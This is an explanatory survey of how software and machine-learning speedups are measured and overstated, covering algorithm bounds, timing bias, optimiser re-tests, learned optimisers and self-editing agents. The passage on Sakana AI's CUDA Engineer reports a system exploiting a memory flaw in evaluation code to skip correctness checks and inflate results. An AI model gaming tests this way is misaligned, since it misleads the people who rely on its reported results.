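A compiler mostly keeps the programmer's method and makes its steps faster, while a better algorithm needs fewer steps. Computer scientists usually compare algorithms by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. Finding a name in an unsorted list of n names takes up to n steps. If the list is in alphabetical order, each step can halve the part left to search, so the search takes about log₂ n steps, or about 20 for a million names. This comparison is called asymptotic because it concerns very large n. It ignores constant factors, so 4n steps and n steps count as equally good.

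Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one problem exactly. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it had a better asymptotic bound in the worst case. For 110 of the families they then calculated an average yearly rate of improvement and compared it with the growth of processor performance from 1978 to 2017:

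| Problem size n | Yearly improvement, median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Progress is faster on larger problems because the gap between the old and new algorithms' step counts widens as the problem size n grows. Reducing n steps to log₂ n steps gives a speedup of 15 times when n is 100 and nearly 4 million times when n is 100 million. The median algorithm family improves faster than hardware only when the problem size reaches about a trillion.

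Rates of improvement also varied widely around the median. Just under half of the families had little or no improvement even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because the first known method took exponentially many steps and a later one did not. A yearly rate is a somewhat artificial description of either group, since the average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. In the first section's terms, most of these histories are one-time jumps spread over decades. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson could not establish why, but some algorithms had already reached the theoretical optimum, and the remaining improvements may be harder to find.

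*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found smoother progress than Sherry and Thompson did, with gains from algorithms 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. The results differ partly because Grace measured performance, which improves as many small refinements add up, while Sherry and Thompson's data exclude refinements that leave the asymptotic bound unchanged.

Sherry and Thompson also calculated their rates from step counts rather than timed programs, so the rates are closer to predictions than to measurements. They could overstate the gains if a new algorithm has a better growth rate but a much larger constant factor. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing the full number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and the gains were almost the same with the constants included. Constants may matter more in the remaining families, because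 complicated algorithms have steps that are harder to count and are more likely to have large constants. The survey also leaves open a question that Mytton asks in *Paper notes*, which is how many published algorithms ever reach the applications that most programmers write.

Timed comparisons exist for a few problems, including SAT solving, the search for values that make a logical formula true. A 2020 test, cited in the writer Gwern's list of measured software speedups, found that performance had improved roughly 2.5-fold since 2000. Software contributed slightly more than hardware to this gain, and new solvers on old computers outperformed old solvers on new computers.

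### Why a better bound may bring no speed

Matrix multiplication, on which much of scientific computing and AI depends, is the standard example of an asymptotic gain that is not realized in practice. The schoolbook method needs n³ multiplications for two matrices with n rows and columns. Splitting each matrix into four blocks turns the problem into eight half-size multiplications and four block additions. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven multiplications but 18 additions. Applying it again within each block reduces the growth from n³ to about n^2.81.

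Counting operations shows where the trick should begin to pay. The schoolbook method uses 2n³ − n² additions and multiplications. One round of Strassen's method, with the schoolbook method for the seven smaller products, uses

7 × [2(n/2)³ − (n/2)²] + 18 × (n/2)² = (7/4)n³ + (11/4)n²

The second total is smaller once n exceeds 15, but real crossover points are far higher. In *Tutorial*, a programmers' forum thread, someone who wrote a guide to fast matrix multiplication doubts that a simple version of Strassen's method would be faster below n = 2,000, and mentions a gain of up to 10 to 20% from a well-tuned version on very large matrices.

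Memory traffic explains much of the difference. The processor reads two numbers and writes one for every addition when it adds two blocks, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. A good multiplication routine loads a small block into the processor's fast cache and uses each number many times before fetching the next. Strassen's method therefore saves some arithmetic but spends more time moving data.

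The possible saving is also modest. One round removes an eighth of the multiplications, so it can give a speedup of at most 8/7, or 1.14. The asymptotic formula assumes that the rounds continue down to single numbers, which would give a speedup of about 5 for n = 4,096. But the later rounds work on small blocks, where the method loses time. Carefully written versions of several fast algorithms have beaten Intel's library on matrices of modest size, so there is a benefit, but the speedup is much closer to 1.14 than to 5.

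Reported speedups can be much larger when the baseline is weak. *A Modified Strassen Algorithm to Accelerate Numpy Large Matrix Multiplication* reports that a plain Python version of Strassen's method was far slower than NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical work. A version that switched to the ordinary method for blocks below size 128 was 8 to 30 times as fast as NumPy, but only on matrices of whole numbers. NumPy uses a highly tuned library for decimal numbers and a much slower routine for whole numbers, so most of the speedup was possible without a new algorithm.

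Theorists have gone well beyond Strassen, lowering the best bound on the exponent to 2.371339 by 2024, according to *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions* (2026). Ignoring constants, this would make multiplying two matrices of size 4,096 about 187 times as fast as with the schoolbook method. In practice the gain is zero, because the algorithms behind the recent records either require unreasonable numerical precision or have enormous constant factors, and Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation of them. If the constant were 1,000, for example, such an algorithm would be faster than the schoolbook method only above n = 59,000, and if it were a million, only above n = 3.5 billion.

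Theorists mainly want to know how fast matrix multiplication could ever be, as Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) explains. Other researchers work on the practical obstacles, one of which is that some schemes use complex numbers, which add arithmetic. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) presents a method that either converts such a scheme into one with ordinary fractions or proves that no equivalent exists.

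### Tuning by hand

Predictions based on a better formula can be far too high, but people also underestimate how much speed ordinary programs leave unused. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, multiplied two matrices of size 4,096 with the schoolbook method on a computer with 18 processor cores. They started from a few lines of Python and improved the program in stages:

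| Version | Time (seconds) | Speedup over previous version | Speedup over Python | Share of the machine's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | – | 1 | under 0.01% |
| Java | 2,373 | 10.8 | 11 | 0.01% |
| C | 543 | 4.4 | 47 | 0.03% |
| Parallel loops | 69.8 | 7.8 | 366 | 0.24% |
| Parallel divide and conquer | 3.80 | 18.4 | 6,727 | 4.3% |
| Vector instructions | 1.10 | 3.5 | 23,224 | 15% |
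| Hand-chosen processor instructions | 0.41 | 2.7 | 62,806 | 40% |

Successive changes to the code cut the time for a matrix calculation from seven hours to less than half a second, although every version did essentially the same arithmetic. Spreading the loops over 18 cores made them only 7.8 times as fast, less than half the ideal 18-fold speedup. The next change, dividing the matrices into blocks that fit in the cache, produced the largest single gain. On a similar machine, swapping two of the loops in the C version made it 6.5 times as fast, because the processor could then read neighbouring numbers in memory one after another.

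The factor of 62,806 is so large partly because the program started in plain Python. PyPy, a project that builds a faster Python, ran a similar comparison in *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) and warned that the gap would be very exaggerated because Python is completely unsuited to this task. A scientist who uses Python would normally call the NumPy library and get most of the speed. Matrix multiplication is also an unusually regular calculation, and it takes up all of this program's running time. If it took up half the running time of a larger program, then by Amdahl's law even a 62,806-fold speedup would only double the overall speed.

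Large unused gains do occur elsewhere, because small inefficiencies multiply. Programmers often solve a new problem by adapting code written for another. MIT CSAIL's account of the work, *Science paper*, gives the example of twenty layers of adapted code, each 80% as efficient as code written for the purpose. The result is about 1% as efficient as it could be, since 0.8 to the twentieth power is 0.012. But someone has to find and remove the layers one by one. Leiserson and colleagues expect such gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. The gains also run out, since the last version in the table could become at most 2.5 times as fast.

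### Errors in the timing

A 60,000-fold speedup is clear without careful statistics, but most reported speedups are small. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) showed in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* that routine timings can get even the direction of a small effect wrong. They tested whether gcc's O3 setting, which applies more optimisations than O2, makes programs faster. They then varied link order and the size of the environment variables, neither of which should matter. Link order is the order in which the build joins a program's compiled pieces, and environment variables are settings that the operating system loads into memory before the program starts.

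On a Perl benchmark, the measured effect of O3 ranged from a 7% slowdown to an 8% speedup across 33 link orders. On a fluid simulation, changing only the environment size moved it from a 12% slowdown to a 9% speedup. Repeated runs with the same setup agreed closely, so repeating the measurement would not have exposed this dependence on setup.

Both details shift where code and data sit in memory. On a simulated processor, for instance, the speed of one compression program depended on whether a frequently used loop fit into a single cache line. To test whether this explained the effect of the environment variables, Mytkowicz and colleagues forced the stack, a region of memory for temporary data, to start at the same address every time. The effect disappeared for every program except the Perl benchmark, which also copies these variables into another part of memory.

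Most programs were less sensitive than these. Across the 12 benchmarks, the median gap between the best and worst link order was 2 percentage points on one machine and 8 on an older one. But the effects researchers were trying to detect were also small. Mytkowicz and colleagues reviewed 88 conference papers with experimental evaluations and found a median reported speedup of 10%. None of the papers dealt adequately with this kind of bias. Most used several benchmarks in the hope that errors would cancel out, but the average across all 12 benchmarks still varied by 7% between setups.

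They recommend randomising the setup. Across 484 combinations of link order and environment size, O3 made the Perl benchmark 1.007 ± 0.003 times as fast. *STABILIZER* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2013) automates this idea with a tool that repeatedly moves a program's code and data to random places in memory while it runs. This averages out lucky and unlucky layouts, and it slows the typical program by less than 7%. Tests of the LLVM compiler with this method showed a clear benefit of O2 over the more basic O1. The effect of O3 over O2 across the benchmark suite was indistinguishable from noise, according to the project page, *Stabilizer*.

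Under Proebsting's law, compilers improve by 3 or 4% a year. Renaming a folder of settings can change some programs' performance by more than that. Researchers can measure decades of compiler progress, but they need randomised setups to tell whether last year's work helped.

### Programs that optimise themselves while running

Many programs in languages such as Java and JavaScript run on a virtual machine, which is a program that executes other programs. The virtual machine usually starts by interpreting the code line by line, tracks which parts run most often, and compiles those parts into fast machine code. The standard expectation is that a program runs slowly while it warms up, then reaches a steady state at full speed.

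Compiling takes time, so the gain depends on how long the program runs. Suppose a function takes 10 milliseconds when interpreted and 2 when compiled, a local speedup of 5, and compiling it takes 400 milliseconds. If the program calls the function 100 times, the total falls from 1,000 milliseconds to 600, an end-to-end speedup of 1.67. With fewer than 50 calls, compiling makes the program slower.

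Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Machine Warmup Blows Hot and Cold*, tested whether programs running on virtual machines reach a steady state of peak performance. They ran small, well-studied benchmarks on several common virtual machines, with 30 fresh runs of each combination and 2,000 repetitions in each run, and used a statistical method to detect shifts in the timings. On the computer with the best results of the three they used, only 43.5% of the combinations of virtual machine and benchmark consistently reached that state. Of the rest, some became slower as they ran, some never settled, and others behaved differently from one run to the next.

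Benchmarkers usually discard the first repetitions and report the rest as peak speed, which misrepresents more than half of these combinations. Even a tiny program under laboratory conditions may not follow the expected curve. Run-time compilation can still make a program many times faster than its interpreted version, even if its speed never settles. The gains usually do not compound, because the virtual machine speeds up the program it is running without becoming better at optimisation.

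### Optimisation by AI agents

AI agents can now attempt the kind of tuning that Leiserson and colleagues did by hand, and several benchmarks compare their results with experts'. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 tasks from ten codebases, and for each task a human developer had already made the software faster. An agent solves a task if its version still gives correct results and achieves at least 95% of the developer's speedup. The leading agents of early 2025 solved fewer than 5%. They often misjudged which part of the program was slow, settled for superficial changes, or struggled with low-level code.

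*SWE-fficiency* (2025), by Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, has 498 tasks from nine widely used Python libraries. Its score is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's, and agents averaged less than 0.15. An agent that reached 90% of the expert's speedup on every task would score 0.9 on *SWE-fficiency* but 0 on *GSO*. *SWE-fficiency* also gives some credit for unchanged code. If the expert made the code 10 times as fast, unchanged code scores 0.1, while its realised share, defined earlier, is zero because that measure counts only the gain. Both sets of results come from 2025 models, so they are a baseline for later agents and do not measure what current ones can do.

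*KernelBench* (2025), by Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, tests how well AI models write kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics chips. Faster kernels make AI training cheaper, so this work could in turn help AI development. The benchmark has 250 tasks based on PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Its main score is the share of tasks on which a model's kernel is both correct and faster than PyTorch by a chosen factor. In the first tests, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks. PyTorch's default code is a less demanding standard than an expert's best kernel for the same task, so the scores are not comparable with those on the other two benchmarks.

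Automated search makes the old timing problems worse. If an agent writes 1,000 variants of a program, none of them truly faster, and random differences in memory layout give the measured speeds a standard deviation of 3%, the best variant will appear nearly 10% faster than the original. A person who tries three variants is much less likely to be misled. Re-timing the best variant in new, randomised setups would remove this error but would not help if the search had found a flaw in the test itself.

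In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and refine kernels over many rounds, and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over common PyTorch operations. Within a day or so, outside programmers who re-ran the published code found that some kernels did not do the required calculation. One measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a large speedup. The company acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system had also exploited weaknesses in the benchmark tasks.

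Sakana apologised, closed the loopholes it had found and said it would revise its paper and results. Later in 2025 its researchers acknowledged that existing kernel benchmarks had loopholes and published a stricter one, robust-kbench, which tests kernels under more varied conditions.

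## Independent tests of claimed speedups in machine learning

Outsiders could check Sakana's kernels quickly because re-running a kernel takes little compute. Claims about faster training take longer to check because each test requires training models from scratch, usually many times. Several groups have run such tests on methods that were supposed to make neural networks learn faster. These methods contribute to algorithmic efficiency, which the growth models described earlier depend on.

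A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples and calculates how the loss, a measure of error, would change if each parameter changed slightly. The optimiser is the rule that turns this information into an adjustment. Adam and its variant AdamW have been the standard optimisers for about a decade. People must also choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments.

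### Changes to the Transformer

The Transformer is the network design behind almost all large language models. Researchers have proposed many modifications that are supposed to give better results for the same training, which counts as a speedup because the standard design would need more compute to match those results. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 modifications in one codebase with one set of training settings, on a model of about 220 million parameters. Most brought no improvement. Narang and colleagues suggested that many modifications help only in the setting their developers had tried, or rely on details of the original code.

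Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications and a model of 1.2 billion parameters, measuring average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. They also trained the unmodified model three times with different random seeds to see how much the score varies by chance. Compared with that variation, six modifications seemed to help, six seemed to hurt and seven made no clear difference. With 19 tests, some apparent gains will be luck, and only two improvements remained after a correction for this. When one of the two, HybridNorm, was tested at 3 billion parameters, training broke down in all three attempts.

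Of the 19 published ideas tested, only Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, held up. It raised average accuracy by 0.9 percentage points with almost no extra compute and trained stably at the larger size. The gain is real but small for a search through that many ideas.

Neither study tuned the settings separately for each modification. This keeps the comparison simple, but a modification that needs a different learning rate would look worse than it is. The failures therefore show only that these modifications do not work without separate tuning.

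### Weak baselines

A new method can seem better than it is when developers tune it carefully but barely tune the old one. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour et al., 2023) re-tested several supposedly efficient methods, including the optimiser Sophia, on models similar to BERT and T5, two older language models. The older optimiser AdamW remained competitive when properly tuned. The ranking of the optimisers could also change late in training, when the learning rate falls towards zero, so a comparison made halfway through can favour the wrong optimiser.

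Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, list ten optimisers with claimed speedups over AdamW of 1.4 to 3 times, eight of them exactly 2. They tested AdamW and ten alternatives, some from that list, on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimiser they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any value that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no further change met that threshold. For the largest models they predicted good settings from those that worked best on the smaller ones.

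They measured speed in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. If AdamW would need 14 billion tokens to reach the loss that another optimiser reaches with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.4. No optimiser did better than that:

| Optimiser | Claimed speedup | Measured speedup with equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | Not significant below 0.5 billion parameters |
| MARS | 2 | Under 1.2 on average for optimisers of this type |
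| Cautious AdamW | 2 | Under 1.2 on average for optimisers of this type |
| Muon | 2 | 1.3 to 1.4 on small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion |
| Soap | 1.4 | 1.3 to 1.4 on small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion |

Soap's developers had tuned AdamW separately for their own comparison, and their claim came closest to the measured result.

A calculation with invented token counts shows how a weak baseline inflates a speedup. Suppose a well-tuned AdamW reaches some target loss after 11 billion tokens and a new optimiser reaches it after 10 billion, a speedup of 1.1. The developers, however, copy AdamW's learning rate from an older recipe in which it is too low, and AdamW then needs 20 billion tokens. They report a speedup of 2, which is the product of two factors:

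20/10 = (20/11) × (11/10) = 1.82 × 1.1

The factor of 1.82 comes from the poor learning rate, so anyone can get it by tuning AdamW, without the new optimiser. A laboratory that already tunes AdamW well and believes the claim will expect to need 5.5 billion tokens instead of 11 billion. It will save 1 billion tokens, 18% of the 5.5 billion it expected to save.

A factor of this size is realistic. Many optimiser papers took their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe, and Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate made training with that recipe up to twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model. A comparison can also be unfair when both optimisers use the same settings, because their best settings may differ. The optimiser Lion, for example, works best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1.

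Careful developers can also end up with a weak baseline. Sophia's developers had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it would have been with full shuffling.

### Gains that shrink with scale

Even with a fair baseline, a speedup measured on a small model may not hold for a large one. The optimisers Muon and Soap both lost most of their advantage between 130 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Both are matrix-based, meaning that they treat the parameters of a layer as a matrix, whereas AdamW scales the adjustment to each parameter separately. An ordinary update to such a matrix is usually much stronger in some directions than in others, and Muon makes it about equally strong in all of them.

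At 1.2 billion parameters, NAdamW, a slight variation on AdamW, gained about as much as Muon. Muon's lower loss also no longer led to better benchmark results. Muon averaged 67.0%, against 67.2% for AdamW. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters if each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

That forecast now looks too pessimistic. The developers of Kimi K2, a model far larger than any in the test, trained it with a variant of Muon. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 have also adopted Muon. These developers would probably not have chosen Muon if it had slowed their large training runs, but their choice does not show how much they gain from it.

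The decline may also be partly avoidable. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) concluded that the gains persist in large models if settings are carried over from small ones in the right way. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed up the re-test in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, holding the overall size of each weight matrix constant instead of controlling it through weight decay. Muon's speedup at 1.2 billion parameters then rose from about 1.1 to between 1.2 and 1.3, and it grew with longer training.

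This time the testers had also invented the modification they were testing, and some of their evidence is weaker than the rest. At 8 billion parameters, the modified Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, but they chose the settings for both runs by hand, a practice their earlier study had warned against. On a public benchmark related to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, the modification lowered the final loss slightly but did not reduce the 3,325 steps Muon needed.

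Even a speedup of 1.1 would save about $9 million on a $100 million training run, if each step costs no more than before.

### Steps and seconds

Matrix-based optimisers do more arithmetic per step, so a saving in tokens or steps is not an equal saving in time. If q is the number of tokens processed per second with the new optimiser, divided by the number with the old one, then

speedup in time = speedup in tokens × q

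In the example above, the new optimiser had a true speedup of 1.1 against a fair baseline, compared with the claimed 2. If each of its steps takes 10% longer, q is 1/1.1 and the speedup in time is exactly 1, so it saves no time. Wen and colleagues counted tokens because earlier work had shown that good code can keep the extra time per step below 10%. Their measured speedup of 1.1 at the largest size therefore corresponds to a speedup of between 1 and 1.1 in time.

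In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared the optimisers Muon and AdamW on one graphics chip, with equal data and with equal training time. They trained two small language models and two small image classifiers, tried 23 combinations of settings for each optimiser, and repeated the final runs with five random seeds. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal time, Muon was still clearly better on images, but on language AdamW's average loss over the run was 3 to 7% lower.

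With Muon, the computer processed only 34 to 47% as many tokens or images per second. On the smaller language model, q was 0.38, so Muon would have needed a token speedup of more than 2.6 to save time. These figures overstate the slowdown for large models, because Akhtar and colleagues used basic code and batches of only 4,096 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. Most of Muon's extra work occurs once per step, however many tokens the step contains, so larger batches mean less extra work per token.

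Tuning also takes time. With one combination chosen at random from the 23, Muon's loss over the run was on average 14% worse than with its best combination, compared with 8% for AdamW. With the best of ten randomly chosen combinations, the average gap was below 1% for both. A laboratory that gives Muon only a quick trial may therefore make the reverse of the weak-baseline error and underestimate the new method.

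### The AlgoPerf competition

AlgoPerf is a public competition whose rules cover baselines, tuning and time. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced it in the hope of ending a "cycle of hype and abandonment" in which new training algorithms attract attention and then disappear. Entrants may change the training algorithm but not the model, the data or the hardware. The competition measures time to result, which is the clock time an algorithm takes to reach a fixed score on data the network did not train on. A run that does not reach that score within the time limit is recorded as taking infinite time.

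*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first round, which had 18 entries from 10 teams and eight main tasks, including image recognition, speech recognition and translation. Under one ruleset, each entry could try five combinations of settings per task, and the fastest counted. The organisers repeated this five times and took the median. Under the other, an entry had to work without outside tuning, and any time it spent tuning itself counted as training time.

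Distributed Shampoo, another matrix-based optimiser, won the ruleset with outside tuning. It took about 28% less time than a NAdamW baseline, a speedup of roughly 1.4. Schedule-Free AdamW won the ruleset without outside tuning. It took 8% less time than that ruleset's baseline, a speedup of about 1.09, and was the only entry to beat it. It was also about 10% faster than the tuned baseline on the seven tasks that both completed.

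The gap between the best entries was much smaller, with Shampoo only about 2% faster than the runner-up on average. Shampoo was the fastest entry on just two of the eight tasks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry. It won because it did reasonably well on nearly every task. Many entries were less consistent, and in the ruleset with outside tuning, 21% of the combinations of entry and task missed the target.

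For this reason, the competition scores entries on how many tasks they finish within a given multiple of the fastest time, rather than on average speedup. Average speedup treats a failed run as though it had succeeded just after the time limit, and would have put an entry with valid results on only half the tasks in third place.

The organisers also had to make sure they were comparing algorithms and not code. Entrants could use either of two programming frameworks, and the same training task could initially run up to 60% faster in one than in the other. They reduced most of these gaps to 12% or less. A 12% gap is small compared with Shampoo's lead over the baseline, but larger than its lead over the runner-up.

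AlgoPerf is therefore good evidence that better optimisers can save wall-clock time, though its tasks did not include training a GPT-style language model of any size. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes a later round that again ranks entries by wall-clock time, and examines how the ranking changes when it is based on training steps instead.

### Optimisers that a machine designed

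People wrote the rules for Muon and Shampoo. In a learned optimiser, a small neural network calculates the adjustments, and meta-training improves that network until models trained with it learn quickly. Of the methods in this section, learned optimisers come closest to self-improvement, because machine learning produces the rule used to train other models.

The largest attempt at a learned optimizer was VeLO, from a team at Google. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) reported that it needed no hyperparameters. They also reported that, measured in training steps rather than seconds, it was at least four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate on half of their test tasks, and more than 16 times as fast on over 14% of them.

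Meta-training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running one of Google's AI chips for 4,000 months. That is about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. If VeLO made training four times as fast, it would take 14 runs the size of GPT-3's to save as much compute as the meta-training used. If it made training only 1.1 times as fast, it would take 110 such runs.

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four of AlgoPerf's tasks against five hand-designed optimisers, all with default settings. They set one target for the training data and another for validation data, which the network had not trained on. A score of 1 means that an optimiser was the fastest on every task:

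| Optimiser | Training targets reached | Time score, training | Validation targets reached | Time score, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1 of 4 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 2 of 4 | 0.36 | 2 of 4 | 0.49 |
| VeLO | 1 of 4 | 0.19 | 3 of 4 | 0.71 |

Even an untuned Adam was far better than VeLO at reducing the training loss, which is what VeLO's meta-training had rewarded. VeLO's steps took somewhat longer on some tasks, but this does not explain the shortfall, because its training score was even lower, at zero, when Rezk and colleagues measured training in steps rather than time. They point instead to a weak baseline in the original comparison and to test tasks that resembled those of VeLO's meta-training. VeLO also turned out to have an important setting, the number of steps the user tells it the run will last. Changing this number could determine whether VeLO reached a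 target.

Rezk and colleagues conclude that VeLO does not provide faster training, but it had the best time score in their validation results, and performance on new data is usually what matters. They suggest that VeLO benefited from fitting the training data less closely, which can help on tasks where networks tend to memorise. Its lead on image recognition was small, at 62,587 seconds against 63,502 for NAdamW. VeLO is useful on some tasks, but there is no sign of a general fourfold gain.

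Later learned optimisers need far less compute to meta-train. *Celo* (2025) took 24 GPU-hours, and its successor, *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), took 4.5. Celo2 was meta-trained only on images of 8 by 8 pixels, yet it remained stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, whereas VeLO had failed on models above 600 million. Part of the improvement came from reducing what the learned part does, since people again choose the learning rate.

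Celo2 beat AdamW on language models but only tied with Muon. At 124 million parameters, its best version reached a loss of 3.3559, compared with 3.3564 for Muon. That difference of 0.0005 is well below the 0.003 that Wen and colleagues required before accepting a new setting. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) improved Celo2's meta-training by devoting more of it to the late stages of long runs, where learned optimisers tend to fail. Their version beat Muon at 30 and 124 million parameters but lost to it at 1.3 billion. The Celo2 paper and this one share a senior author, and both report tests by the optimisers' own developers, so the small wins have not yet been independently checked.

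A search program rather than meta-training produced the optimizer Lion. Its developers claimed that it outperformed Adam on a wide range of tasks, but in Wen and colleagues' test it roughly matched AdamW and was at most 5% slower.

Machines can design optimisers about as good as the best human ones, at least for small models, but the new optimisers have not yet sped up the design of later ones. Huang and colleagues used AdamW for the meta-training. Their version of Celo2 started by imitating Muon, and it still relies on the matrix calculation that Muon's human designers chose.

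## Experiments with systems that improve themselves

In 2021, Metz and colleagues developed a learned optimiser that took part in its own meta-training. This made a closed loop, in which the optimiser's output changed the optimiser, which then produced the next output. A system in such a loop can get better at its task without getting better at improving itself. To detect the second kind of improvement, experimenters have to compare how much earlier and later versions improve with the same effort, but few experiments include this comparison.

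EURISKO, one of the first attempts at a self-improving program, grew out of AM, Douglas Lenat's 1976 program that discovered mathematical concepts by making small changes to the code that defined known ones. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute AM's limits to its inability to find new heuristics, the rules of thumb it used to choose what to try. Lenat therefore designed EURISKO to explore heuristics as well, so that it might improve its own methods of discovery.

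Getting a program to discover new heuristics was much harder than Lenat had expected. In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, he explained that AM had worked because its programming language, LISP, is closely related to mathematics. Small changes to the LISP definition of a useful concept often produced another useful concept, but similar changes to a heuristic almost always produced a useless rule. Lenat then designed a language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, so that small changes usually made sense again. Using this language, his program EURISKO found some powerful heuristics. In 1981 it also won a tournament of Traveller, a game of designing fleets, with some help from Lenat, according to the science writer George Johnson.

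EURISKO could also edit the code that controlled its own search, but Lenat reported that this had "always resulted in bugs", partly because the program had not mastered programming. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) concluded more generally from the project that a discovery program needs a close match between how it writes ideas down and what they mean. Lenat himself created much of that match in EURISKO.

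### Agents that rewrite their scaffold

Language models can usually edit a program without breaking it, which removes EURISKO's most basic obstacle. The Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) was an early system of this kind, in which a program wrote other programs and was revised according to how useful they were. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a single agent both solves programming tasks and edits its own code.

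The name refers to a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber. In *Goedel Machines*, a program rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are out of reach for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their loop starts from one simple agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files, and each iteration has four steps:

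1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores and few existing children raise an agent's chances, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The most promising agents get a further 140.

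A child that works joins the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. This mattered because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents. Only the scaffold evolves, while the language model and the rules for choosing parents stay the same.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 iterations on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, and another 80 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and had significant costs for model use. They then tried the best agents in other settings:

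| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, model used in the run (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

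The agents also improved on tasks that did not guide the search, but some of these gains were smaller. On Polyglot, the evolved agent gained 24 points on the 50 tasks used for selection and 16.5 on the full benchmark, or 69% as much. Picking the best of many agents on 50 tasks favours those that were lucky or happened to suit those tasks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot, but the Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the SWE-bench agent.

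Some of the new features were better tools, such as one that replaces a few lines instead of a whole file. Others made the agent attempt a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt, which uses more computing per task. Sunehag calls success that comes from more work "grind", as opposed to reaching the same result with less work. A score that counts only solved tasks does not distinguish between them.

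Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether the evolved agents were also better at improving agents by repeating the experiment with the starting agent doing all the editing. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, while those in the original experiment kept rising. The evolved agents therefore seem to have been better editors. But the comparison is between whole runs, so it does not show that an agent with a higher score is a better parent.

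### High scores and good descendants

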